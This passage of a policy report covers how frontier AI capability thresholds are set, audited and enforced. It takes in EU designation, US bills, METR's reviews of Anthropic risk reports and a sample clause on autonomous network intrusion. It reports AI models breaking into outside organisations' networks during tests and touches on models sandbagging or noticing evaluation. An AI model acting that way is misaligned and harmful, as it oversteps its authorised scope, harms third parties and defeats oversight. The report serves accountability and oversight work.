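| Voting rule | Chance that the duty applies if the model is over the threshold | Chance that the duty applies if it is under |
|---|---|---|
| All three must find that the model is over | 51% | 1% |
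| A majority decides | 90% | 10% |
| All three must find that the model is under, or the duty applies | 99% | 49% |

The last rule is a rule-out standard expressed as a vote. In practice, the experts will see the same evidence and may make the same mistake, so a panel adds less protection than these figures suggest.

### The European Commission as decider

The EU's AI Act gives the decision to a regulator. Under Article 52, the European Commission can put a model in the strictest category even if it is below the Act's compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel.

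The Commission judges such a model by the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include its size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission can therefore designate a model partly for its reach, without proving that the model passed any particular test.

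The Commission selects up to 60 independent experts for the scientific panel. The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the strictest category. The alert must give reasons, but the Commission does not have to follow it, and the panel cannot designate a model itself. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer.

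The Commission has better access to evidence than most private experts do. It can demand information, and it can evaluate a model through its programming interface or, if necessary, its source code. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can fine a developer that refuses access.

A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but it must wait at least six months after the decision and give new, detailed and objective reasons. By then, a successor may have replaced the model. The developer also normally has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Bringing a case does not automatically suspend the developer's duties, and EU judges usually overturn a complex technical assessment only if they find an obvious error. So a developer that disagrees with the Commission's reading of the benchmarks has its best chance of changing it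 before the designation.

### Who has to prove what before the US government can block a model

Several proposals in Congress would let the federal government stop a dangerous model, but they differ in who has to act first and who loses if the evidence is unclear. None had become law by early December 2026.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, which Politico published in October, gives the final decision to a judge. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order and show an imminent catastrophic risk. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft does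 not tell the court to weigh the harm of not issuing one.

One argument for this design is that a judge can stop an official who wants to punish a company for political reasons. Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of "a capricious executive branch". But the model could stay in use while the court heard the case, unless the judge granted an urgent order to stop it. The judge would also have to resolve a technical dispute without relying on the people who had tested the model.

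Under the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model without first going to court. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding, would last up to 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington.

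The FRONTIER Act therefore puts the burden of proof on the government, as Anthropic's draft does, but an order under the Act binds the developer as soon as it is served. If the hearing took a month, the model would be off the market for that month under the Act, but could be on the market under Anthropic's draft.

The July bill also has two drafting problems:

- It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster, and an "imminent" one as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". Read literally, the risk has to be near but the disaster does not, so a present risk of an attack in five years would count. A developer would reply that "imminent" must mean that the harm itself is close.
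- The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a finding, but only by applying methods that the Secretary has already published, as the text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) on Rep. Lori Trahan's website provides. A Secretary who never publishes any methods avoids this work and gives the developer less to attack.

The original bill went to a House committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since revised it. The new version keeps a power to block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

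The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards, and would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or public use. The Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill would also create an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). "Immediate danger" is narrower than the FRONTIER Act's "present or impending" risk, because it suggests the harm could happen now. The emergency power would take effect almost at once, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months.

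Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would instead require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would verify the models, and the government could keep one off the market without proving an emergency. Hashim and his co-authors say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

| Proposal | Who has to act | If the evidence is unclear |
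|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | The government must persuade a judge | The model stays in use |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The Secretary issues an order and must justify it if the developer asks for a hearing | The model is suspended until the hearing, where the order should fail |
| SAFE AI Act | The developer must meet government standards; the Secretary can also issue emergency orders | Depends on how the standards treat doubt |
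| MONITOR Act | The developer must get approval | The model probably stays unreleased |

Suppose the evidence shows a 30% chance that a model could cause a catastrophe. The government would lose in court under the ordinary civil standard, which requires a probability above 50%. Yet if wrongly clearing a dangerous model does nine times as much harm as wrongly restricting a safe one, any probability above 10% justifies restriction. A legislature can leave such cases to judges and still let the government win them by requiring it to prove only a "substantial possibility" of catastrophe, or by requiring the developer to rule it out.

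An approval system protects the public better against uncertainty, but it makes every developer wait, including those with safe models. If it covers only release, it leaves internal use uncontrolled, and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The law must also settle what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. An overworked regulator will let dangerous models through if a missed deadline counts as approval. If it counts as refusal, the regulator can block a safe model by doing nothing, and the developer will need a court that can order the regulator to decide.

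## What an auditor needs to give an opinion

Courts and regulators can settle disputes over a threshold, but a customer or government may want an auditor to check a developer's claims before any dispute arises. The developer claims, for example, that "this model was below the High level on 1 March", and the auditor reports whether the evidence supports the claim under stated criteria.

Unlike an auditor, who can decline to give an opinion, a judge has to reach a decision even if the evidence is poor, and she uses the burden of proof to decide who loses. A judge can also work out what "hardened" means during the trial, while an auditor needs a usable definition before starting.

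### Criteria good enough to audit against

The main international standard for this work is ISAE 3000, which covers assurance on almost anything except past financial accounts. An auditor may accept a job under it only if the criteria are suitable, and it lists five characteristics that suitable criteria must have.

The table applies them to three thresholds: SB 53's compute figure, OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, and the proposal by Anterola and colleagues to act once a model completes a 32-step simulated attack. The scores are rough judgments for a reader who wants to know whether a model would be dangerous if hackers used it.

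| Mark of suitable criteria | 10^26 training operations | 32-step simulated attack | OpenAI's Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance: does the result help the reader decide? | Poor: compute is a distant proxy for hacking ability | Good | Good: it names the danger itself |
| Completeness: does it cover everything that could change the decision? | Poor: it ignores computing power used after training | Fair: it covers one kind of attack on one network | Fair: it covers the worst attacks but not common fraud |
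| Reliability: would different auditors get similar results? | Good, once someone settles what counts | Good, if the budget, software and number of attempts are fixed | Poor: "many", "hardened" and "novel" have no definitions |
| Neutrality: is it free from bias? | Good | Fair: one lucky run is enough | Fair: the company wrote it and applies it to itself |
| Understandability: can readers follow it? | Good | Good | Fair: the idea is clear but the boundary is not |

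The poor reliability of OpenAI's level is the worst defect for an auditor, but OpenAI could fix much of it by publishing definitions of the disputed words before the audit.

The scores also depend on what the reader wants to know. If the question is whether SB 53 covers a model, the number of training operations is the right measure. ISAE 3000 presumes that criteria set by law are suitable unless there is a reason to doubt them. SB 53 obliges a company to follow its own thresholds, but that obligation alone does not give those thresholds the same presumption.

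In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing is premature, because AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify, and nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. This is a strong objection to auditing a claim such as "our models are safe", but a weaker one to auditing narrower claims about which tests a company ran and what it did with the results.

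### Three kinds of report

An auditor who gives reasonable assurance has done enough work to state whether, in her opinion, the claim is correct, as in the yearly audit of a company's accounts, though a low risk of error remains. Limited assurance involves less work, and the auditor reports only that nothing has come to her attention to suggest the claim is wrong. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the auditor agree on a list of checks, and the auditor reports the results without giving an opinion.

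The claim "the tests were run as specified" suits agreed-upon procedures if the parties can list every check that matters. The auditor might report that 3 of 200 runs exceeded the time limit, and the parties would decide whether that affects the result. If they want a verdict on the whole test, she can often give reasonable assurance, because she can compare the logs with a complete specification. Sampling also helps, because if 5% of a large number of runs broke the rules, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

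The claim "the model is below the threshold" is much harder to support, because no sample of logs can show what the model would have done with better prompts or tools. The non-profit research group METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model did so well that METR could not use the results to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but to reach that judgment METR had to rely partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

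A reader who depends on this second claim needs reasonable assurance. Limited assurance would be dangerous because an auditor who checks less is more likely to miss a dangerous ability. If nobody can give reasonable assurance, the parties can have an auditor check the tests and an expert appointed under the contract decide what the tests prove about the model.

### Proposals for auditing frontier developers

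In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit of an AI company can provide. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells her and mostly draws conclusions about one system. At the higher levels, she relies less on the company's word and examines the whole organisation.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Recommended use |
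|---|---|---|
| 1 | Match the best current practice, relying on the company for much of the evidence | A starting point for all frontier AI |
| 2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted | Pilot projects, since it is not yet feasible |
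| 4 | Rule out deception that would materially affect the findings | Pilot projects, since it is not yet feasible |

An auditor needs more access at higher levels. It can include a model's internal workings, the training process, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Some auditors might read the most sensitive material only at the company's offices, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

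Even modest cooperation can help. In 2025 OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" from METR, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states that the answers made METR more confident that its GPT-5 results were not misleading. But the answers were OpenAI's own statements, so an auditor working at level 2 would want to check some of them against other records.

Brundage and colleagues want audits of all frontier developers to cover systems used only internally as well as released products. New releases and serious incidents should prompt further reviews. Each finding should list the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when any of them stops being true.

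A threshold that triggers an audit can be cruder than one that triggers safeguards, because a false alarm costs less. Suppose an audit costs $2 million and the safeguards for a dangerous model cost $200 million. A compute threshold that catches a few harmless models may be accurate enough for requiring the audit but not the safeguards.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic illustrates how much an outside assessor can conclude today. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into eight claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. An assessor can examine these claims one at a time. The conclusion is harder to test because "low" is another word of degree. The previous report had rated the same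 risk "very low", according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but did neither.

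The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. An auditor applying ISAE 3000 could not give reasonable assurance based on a best guess. The reviewers' main reason for agreeing could also stop being true as soon as Anthropic trained a more capable model.

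An auditor needs to see what a company has withheld, even when there is a good reason to keep it secret. Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of the report, and when Jurkovic and colleagues read them, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's access improved that same month. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

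In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. Anthropic publicly reported that the speed-up in its research was "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

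An estimate of 1.97 is weak evidence that the true figure is below 2. If its standard error were 0.2, for example, there would be about a 44% chance that the true figure was above 2, before allowing for Anthropic's view that its estimate was too high. A rule-out standard would treat the threshold as met. An auditor asked about the public claim should also object to its wording, because leaving out the uncertainty can mislead readers.

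### What the law requires of outside assessors

The EU's Code of Practice has the strongest requirement. Developers that sign it must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, in addition to doing their own tests. The two main exceptions are when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, and when the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not require an auditor's opinion on whether a model is below a threshold.

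SB 53 requires much less than California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have required a yearly independent audit. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none could probably comply by disclosing that. The amended RAISE Act follows SB 53's approach.

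According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence voluntarily pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Under this wording, a company could hire an evaluator who runs tests but gives no opinion on its compliance.

### Records that make a later dispute decidable

An auditor or judge who arrives a year later can only work with what the developer kept.

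| Record | Question it can settle |
|---|---|
| Model snapshot | Which exact version did the testers use, and with which safety filters? |
| Test settings | Which prompts, tools, attempts and spending limits did they use? |
| Full logs | What did the model do, and did it notice that it was being tested? |
| Failed and abandoned runs | Did a run crash, or did someone stop it when the score began to rise? |
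| Dissenting views | Did anyone inside the company think the model was over the threshold? |
| Dated decision | Who classified the model, when, and under which version of the framework? |

A developer can prove later which version of a model it tested without handing over the model. It can keep the model's files under its own security and give the auditor a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from those files. The code would almost certainly change if anyone altered the files.

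Summaries cannot replace full logs. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, and found three break-ins at outside organisations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling records for METR. Those transcripts revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. If it had kept only its first list of suspicious cases, nobody could have discovered the fourth incident from its records.

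A single official classification can hide the fact that the decision was close, so the record should include any disagreement. This can also protect the company by showing that managers considered an objection and had reasons for rejecting it. The date would have helped with OpenAI's Astra, where it is unclear whether the duty to halt began before the company restarted training.

The law covers only part of what an auditor needs. SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents but requires it to keep the unredacted information for five years. The EU's Code requires signatories to keep documentation of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. New York's original RAISE Act would have required more detail. Developers would have had to keep enough information about their tests for a third party to repeat them, for as long as the model was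 in use plus five years.

A drafter can write into the contract that a test without complete records does not count as evidence that a model is below the threshold. The drafter should not rely on courts to punish missing records. American federal courts can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party meant to keep them from the other side, not if it was merely careless.

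### Independence, secrecy and scarce expertise

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw. He also thinks METR has too few people for the job, and he points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted METR.

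METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk, which is evidence that METR does not simply approve what Anthropic writes. The point about revocable access is harder to answer, because an assessor who fears losing access may soften a criticism without anyone noticing. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators rule out holding its shares or depending on it financially, but neither condition deals with this problem. A contract or statute can address it by fixing the auditor's term and allowing dismissal only for stated reasons. Brundage and colleagues would add waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and a body that oversees the auditors.

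Secrecy is a harder problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern for safety as well as for business. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that the redactions had affected the evidence it could show. Readers therefore knew how much they were taking on trust, but they could not check METR's reasoning, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

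One way to reduce this problem is to have the assessor judge the redactions too. METR (2026) did this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It saw the redacted passages and assessed the redactions against four criteria. Another way is to give the full audit report to the regulator, which can then ask a second expert to examine the hidden evidence, so that a decision about an important threshold doesn't depend on one auditor's reading of ambiguous data.

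The shortage of experts affects some audit work more than the rest. Ordinary auditors and security firms already have the skills to check that a log is complete, that the settings match the contract and that nobody changed the model after the test. ISAE 3000 also lets an auditor use a specialist's work, as long as the auditor takes responsibility for the opinion. The few people who understand how a frontier model might hide its abilities can then concentrate on whether the tests would have revealed those abilities.

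## A sample clause, built and tested

The clause below tries to define one threshold clearly enough for an auditor to check. It covers a model's ability to break into computer networks on its own, and assumes a binding agreement between an AI developer and a public agency. The clause is an illustration written for this report, and no company or government has adopted it.

The clause defines the dangerous ability in words, then adds a test to assign the burden of proof. A model that reaches the test's mark is presumed to have the ability unless the developer proves otherwise. The EU's AI Act uses its compute threshold in a similar way. President Biden's executive order also paired a broad definition with a number. But as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains, developers had to report general-purpose models based on the number alone, pending a better standard from the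 Commerce Department. Relying on one number gives developers a reason to design around it, an example of Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops working well once people make it a target.

### The duty and the test

> **Part 1: Purpose and duty.** This clause protects people from AI models that can break into defended networks on their own. A Model has the Capability if, with the tools of a skilled attacker, it can take control of Defended Networks without Human Help in at least one attempt out of ten. The Developer must apply the safeguards in Schedule 1 to every Model that has the Capability. A "Defended Network" is an organisation's network that has current security updates, limits what each user can reach, and has staff who watch for intruders. "Control" means the power to change any user's access. "Human Help" means that a person chooses a step, supplies information or repairs a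 tool after the attempt starts. Choosing the target, stating the goal and supplying tools beforehand are not Human Help. "Model" includes a group of models working together.

The purpose sentence gives a judge a reason to prefer one reading of the clause over another. The definitions settle two of the arguments about OpenAI's Critical level, the ones over what "hardened" and "without human intervention" mean.

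The one-in-ten threshold is a choice, not a scientific finding. At that rate, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success. A drafter could choose one in a hundred instead, but testers would then need to see about 280 failures in a row to conclude with similar confidence that the model's success rate was below the threshold.

> **Part 2. The test.** The Institute named in Schedule 2 gives the Model 25 attempts on each of four private simulated networks, with the Model's safety filters off. The networks have no deliberately planted way in and meet the definition of a Defended Network, except that nobody is watching for intruders. Each attempt may use up to seven days and $1,000 of computing, at the prices in Schedule 2. If the Model takes control in ten or more of the 100 attempts, everyone must presume that it has the Capability from the day the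 Institute reports the result. The same presumption begins when the Developer learns that a Model has taken control of an outside organisation's network without Human Help. The Developer can overturn a presumption by proving at least a 90% chance that the Model lacks the Capability. Safeguards the Developer has added do not count as proof.

The test resembles Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the UK government's AI Security Institute built with a security firm. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours at a median cost of $429, so the clause's limits leave some room for slower models.

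The 90% figure comes from the nine-to-one comparison of harms in the discussion of merger cases. The developer could realistically meet it, because the test is easier for the model than the conditions the definition describes. The AI Security Institute has acknowledged that its ranges (simulated networks) had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. A developer could run the model against a network with security staff and show that the staff nearly always catch the model.

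> **Part 3: Unclear results.** If the Model takes control in five attempts or fewer, it clears the test. If it takes control in six to nine, the result is unclear, and the Institute must give the Model 400 new attempts within 30 days, 100 on each network. The Model clears this longer test if it takes control in 30 attempts or fewer. Otherwise the presumption in Part 2 begins. Each version of a Model gets only one longer test. The Institute must repeat any attempt affected by a technical fault or a mistake in the setup, and the result is unclear until it does. Even if a Model clears the test, the Agency may prove from other evidence that the Model probably has the Capability.

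OpenAI's framework has no rule for results like these. The clause gives the cut-offs as counts of successes, so nobody can argue over which confidence interval formula to use. If the attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of exactly one in ten has about a 6% chance of clearing the first test and about an 8% chance of clearing at least one of the two.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error in Zero Energy gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Under Part 3's rule on mistakes, the model's perfect score would have counted as unclear until the institute repeated the affected runs.

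### Testing and avoidance

> Part 4: Duty to test. The Developer must have each Model tested before anyone uses it outside a sealed test environment, before release, after any training or new tool that could have made it more capable, and at least every 90 days while it is in use. The Developer must try as hard to bring out the Model's hacking ability as it does to raise the scores of its most important products. At a minimum, it must spend 200 expert hours preparing the Model on practice networks, give it the best tools the Developer has, and submit its most capable version. If the Model shows signs of deliberately holding back, a low score does not clear it. If the Developer breaks this Part, the Model counts as having the Capability for 180 days, and after that until it clears a proper test.

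The comparison with important products is based on Johnson & Johnson's promise to treat surgical robots like its other priority devices. The 180-day period prevents a developer from skimping on testing and then running the proper test once someone notices.

A model can also improve between releases. The AI Security Institute found that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a range no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. For models that hold back, OpenAI's framework lets the company use a cautious upper estimate of their ability. The clause avoids an argument about that estimate because a suspicious low score cannot clear the model.

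> Part 5: No avoidance. The Developer must not lower a Model's measured ability without equally lowering its real ability. Splitting up a system or moving it to another company does not take it outside this clause. The Agency does not have to prove a motive. A breach of this Part has the same result as a breach of Part 4.

The sellers in the Krafton case had the chief executive's messages to show why he acted. An agency usually won't have such evidence, so Part 5 applies regardless of motive. It still allows the developer to make a model less dangerous.

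### Deciding a dispute

> Part 6: The Panel. Either side may send a dispute about this clause to a Panel of three experts. Each side appoints one within ten days. The academy named in Schedule 2 appoints the third and fills any empty seat. The Panel interprets the technical words and decides whether a dispute is within its authority. It may run its own tests, and the Developer must give it all the records and the Model without safety filters. It decides by majority, with written reasons, within 45 days. A court may correct a legal error or an obvious technical one. If the Panel misses its deadline, either side may ask a court to order a decision.

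Unlike the accountants in the *Penton* case, the Panel can investigate for itself. The Institute has no say in appointments because the Panel may have to judge the Institute's work.

> Part 7: Interim safeguards. While a result is unclear or a presumption is in dispute, the Developer must run the Model only on systems that record its actions and can stop them, must block its internet access except to sites the Agency approved, and must not give it to new users. Existing customers may keep using the Model with hacking requests blocked. The Agency may let named security teams use the Model to find and fix flaws. If nobody disputes a presumption within ten days, the full safeguards in Schedule 1 apply.

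Without Part 7, a developer could profit by dragging out the dispute. But an agency could also abuse Part 7. If a new model would earn $2 million a day, a 45-day dispute would cost the developer $90 million. The clause therefore limits interim safeguards to two situations that the Agency cannot create just by voicing a suspicion.

The exception for security teams adds risk, but a complete block would also do harm. OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra's hacking abilities would also prevent some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

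### Keeping the clause current

> Part 8: Replacing the test. The Institute must start building new networks when any model takes control in 50 of 100 attempts, or when details of a network leak. It must run the old and new tests on at least five models, including two that cleared the old one, and set the new marks so that both tests sort those models the same way. The old test applies until the Panel approves the new marks. A new test does not release a Model that already has the Capability. If the Institute cannot run a test on time, the reserve institute named in Schedule 2 must run it.

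California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar fallback, which would have kept its original compute threshold in force if the regulator failed to set a new one in time. The clause includes a reserve institute because even a government tester can become unavailable. The UK's AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its own test agents acted against real people, and it resumed most of its evaluation work only around the start of October (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

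> Part 9: Changes. The version of this clause in force when the Developer starts training a Model governs that Model, unless a later version is stricter. A change that weakens the clause needs both sides' written agreement and takes effect 90 days after the Developer publishes it with reasons. A rival's weaker safeguards are not a sufficient reason for weakening the clause.

Part 9 specifies which version governs, which SB 53 leaves open. It also bars the kind of exception for rivals' conduct that OpenAI kept in its own framework.

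> Part 10: Records. The Developer and the Institute must keep the exact Model tested, the settings, the full logs, every abandoned attempt, any dissenting opinion inside the Developer, and the dated result. They must keep them for five years after the Developer stops using the Model. A test without these records cannot clear a Model.

Two reports on the same model can differ enough to matter. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts according to the OpenAI safety report that Anterola and colleagues used, but in 3 of 10 according to the AI Security Institute. The difference may be due to chance, a different version or different settings, and someone with full records could find out which.

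### A model just under the line

Suppose a model takes control in 8 of its 100 attempts. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.5% to 15%, so the true rate could easily be above or below 10%. Because the result is unclear, the Agency prevails for now, and the interim safeguards apply for up to 30 days.

The model then takes the longer test. If its true rate is 5%, it has about a 99% chance of clearing the test. If its true rate is 8%, the chance drops to about 40%, and the developer will probably have to persuade the Panel that the model falls below the threshold. The evidence will be the Institute's logs and any trial against a network with live defenders.

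The clause still leaves some risk below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 7% would pass the longer test about 70% of the time, although an attacker with ten attempts would have roughly a 50% chance of breaking in. Fixing that requires both a lower threshold and an even longer, more expensive test.

### A real attack by a model that passed

GPT-5.6 Sol is nearly a real example. It failed every attempt at Zero Energy, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), but it was one of the models that attacked Hugging Face in July.

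If the clause had been in force, and the logs showed that the models took control of Hugging Face's network without Human Help, the presumption would have begun when OpenAI learned of the attack. The Agency would have the stronger case, since OpenAI would have to show a 90% chance that the models lacked the Capability. According to Axios, OpenAI has said that retrospective testing suggests its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. That would not help OpenAI here, because Part 2 covers what a model can do without added safeguards.

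OpenAI would have better arguments about the target and the success rate. It could try to prove that Hugging Face did not have a Defended Network, using the victim's security records if it could get them. It could also look for failed attacks, because one success in 60 serious attempts on similar networks would be strong evidence of a success rate below one in ten. The Agency would reply that many of the failures were brief probes, not attempts, and the clause does not define an attempt outside the test.

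It also does not settle which model is responsible. A more capable, unreleased model took part in the attack, and Sol might have failed without it. Part 1 covers the models as a group, but OpenAI could argue that it should be free to use Sol alone.

### A developer that holds back effort

A developer submits an old version of its model after 30 hours of preparation, and the model takes control in 2 of 100 attempts. The Agency wins its case with the version number and the timesheets alone, without having to show that the model is dangerous or that anyone at the company meant to cheat.

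Effort matters because a larger computing budget can improve results. On the 32-step attack, Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59% when testers raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off.

The case is harder if the developer spends all 200 hours but assigns its least able staff. The Agency would have to compare this work with the developer's work on its important products, and the Panel would decide whether the difference was large enough to be a breach. The clause also relies on someone noticing a possible breach, so the Agency needs the right to inspect records at random, not just after a complaint.

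### A test that every strong model passes

Suppose every leading model takes control in at least 90 of 100 attempts. A smaller developer, whose model scored 92, objects that the old simulated networks are now easier to break into than real ones, because organisations have started using AI to defend themselves. The Agency wins for now because Part 8 keeps the old test in force. The developer's best evidence would again be a trial against up-to-date defences, and it might well succeed.

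A saturated test also hides differences between the models that pass it. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview's April version was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but several nearly saturated benchmarks hardly showed the difference. This does not affect the clause, because it has only one level.

Part 8 may not produce that test in time. Its early warning at 50 successes depends on gradual progress, but GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and its successor GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished. Constantin reports that the network had taken five months to design, build and secure. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), warned that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". The Institute should therefore always have the next set of networks under construction, and the agreement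 should provide the funding.

### The commercial version

Two companies that want to divide money usually care more about certainty than about capturing every dangerous model. They can drop the broad definition and use the score alone, with a date and a cap:

> The Customer pays the Supplier an extra $10 million a year from the day the Institute reports that the Model took control in ten or more of 100 attempts, or from 1 January 2029 if that comes first. The extra payments end when they total $30 million. The Institute's report is final unless it contains an obvious error.

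If the parties disagree about whether the model passed in March or September 2027, the total is still $30 million, and the dispute only affects whether payments start six months earlier. Microsoft and OpenAI went further in 2026 and removed the capability condition. That makes sense if both companies care more about the date than the capability.

The supplier now wants its model to pass, so the contract should allow only one test every six months and forbid training on the test networks. Interim safeguards are no longer needed, and the customer can put any disputed amount in escrow until the Panel decides.

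### The criminal version

A criminal statute has to tell a developer in advance exactly what it must not do. American prosecutors must also prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, so they could not rely on a presumption that the developer has to disprove. The offence should therefore leave out the broad definition and punish a knowing act:

> A developer commits an offence if it releases its Model without the safeguards in Schedule 1, knowing that an official test found that the Model took control in ten or more of 100 attempts.

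A prosecutor could prove this with the test report, evidence that the developer had received it, and the release date. A public agency should adopt the test by formal rule, because a court may object if a private institute can change what counts as a crime. Any new test should apply only to releases made after the agency publishes it.

This version would miss a developer that never tests its models, so the statute needs a separate offence of knowingly skipping a required test. This version would also miss a dangerous model that scored nine. The civil version could still cover that model through its presumption and panel, since the consequence is safeguards rather than a conviction.

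### Would it work, and would anyone sign it?

A ten-part clause gives lawyers many terms to dispute. "Could have made it more capable" and "signs of deliberately holding back" are vague, and a developer with a large legal budget could contest either for months. But the clause shifts many disputes from what a model might do to what the developer did, which logs can often settle. Drafting also costs less if many developers use the same text. If the parties will accept only a short clause, they should keep the test, the rule for unclear results, the duty to make an effort and the records, since an enforcer can do little without them.

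A more serious worry is that the presumption will become the real rule. Panel members may find it safer to follow a score than to defend their own judgment, and developers will aim for five successes or fewer. To limit this, the clause lets a real attack create the same presumption and lets the Agency disregard a low score, but these provisions will mean little if nobody uses them. The parties should review the clause every two years. If no one has ever overturned or disregarded a score, they should check whether the test is that good or the Panel has stopped thinking about the definition. Some movement toward a fixed rule is acceptable, because developers must be able to predict the result.

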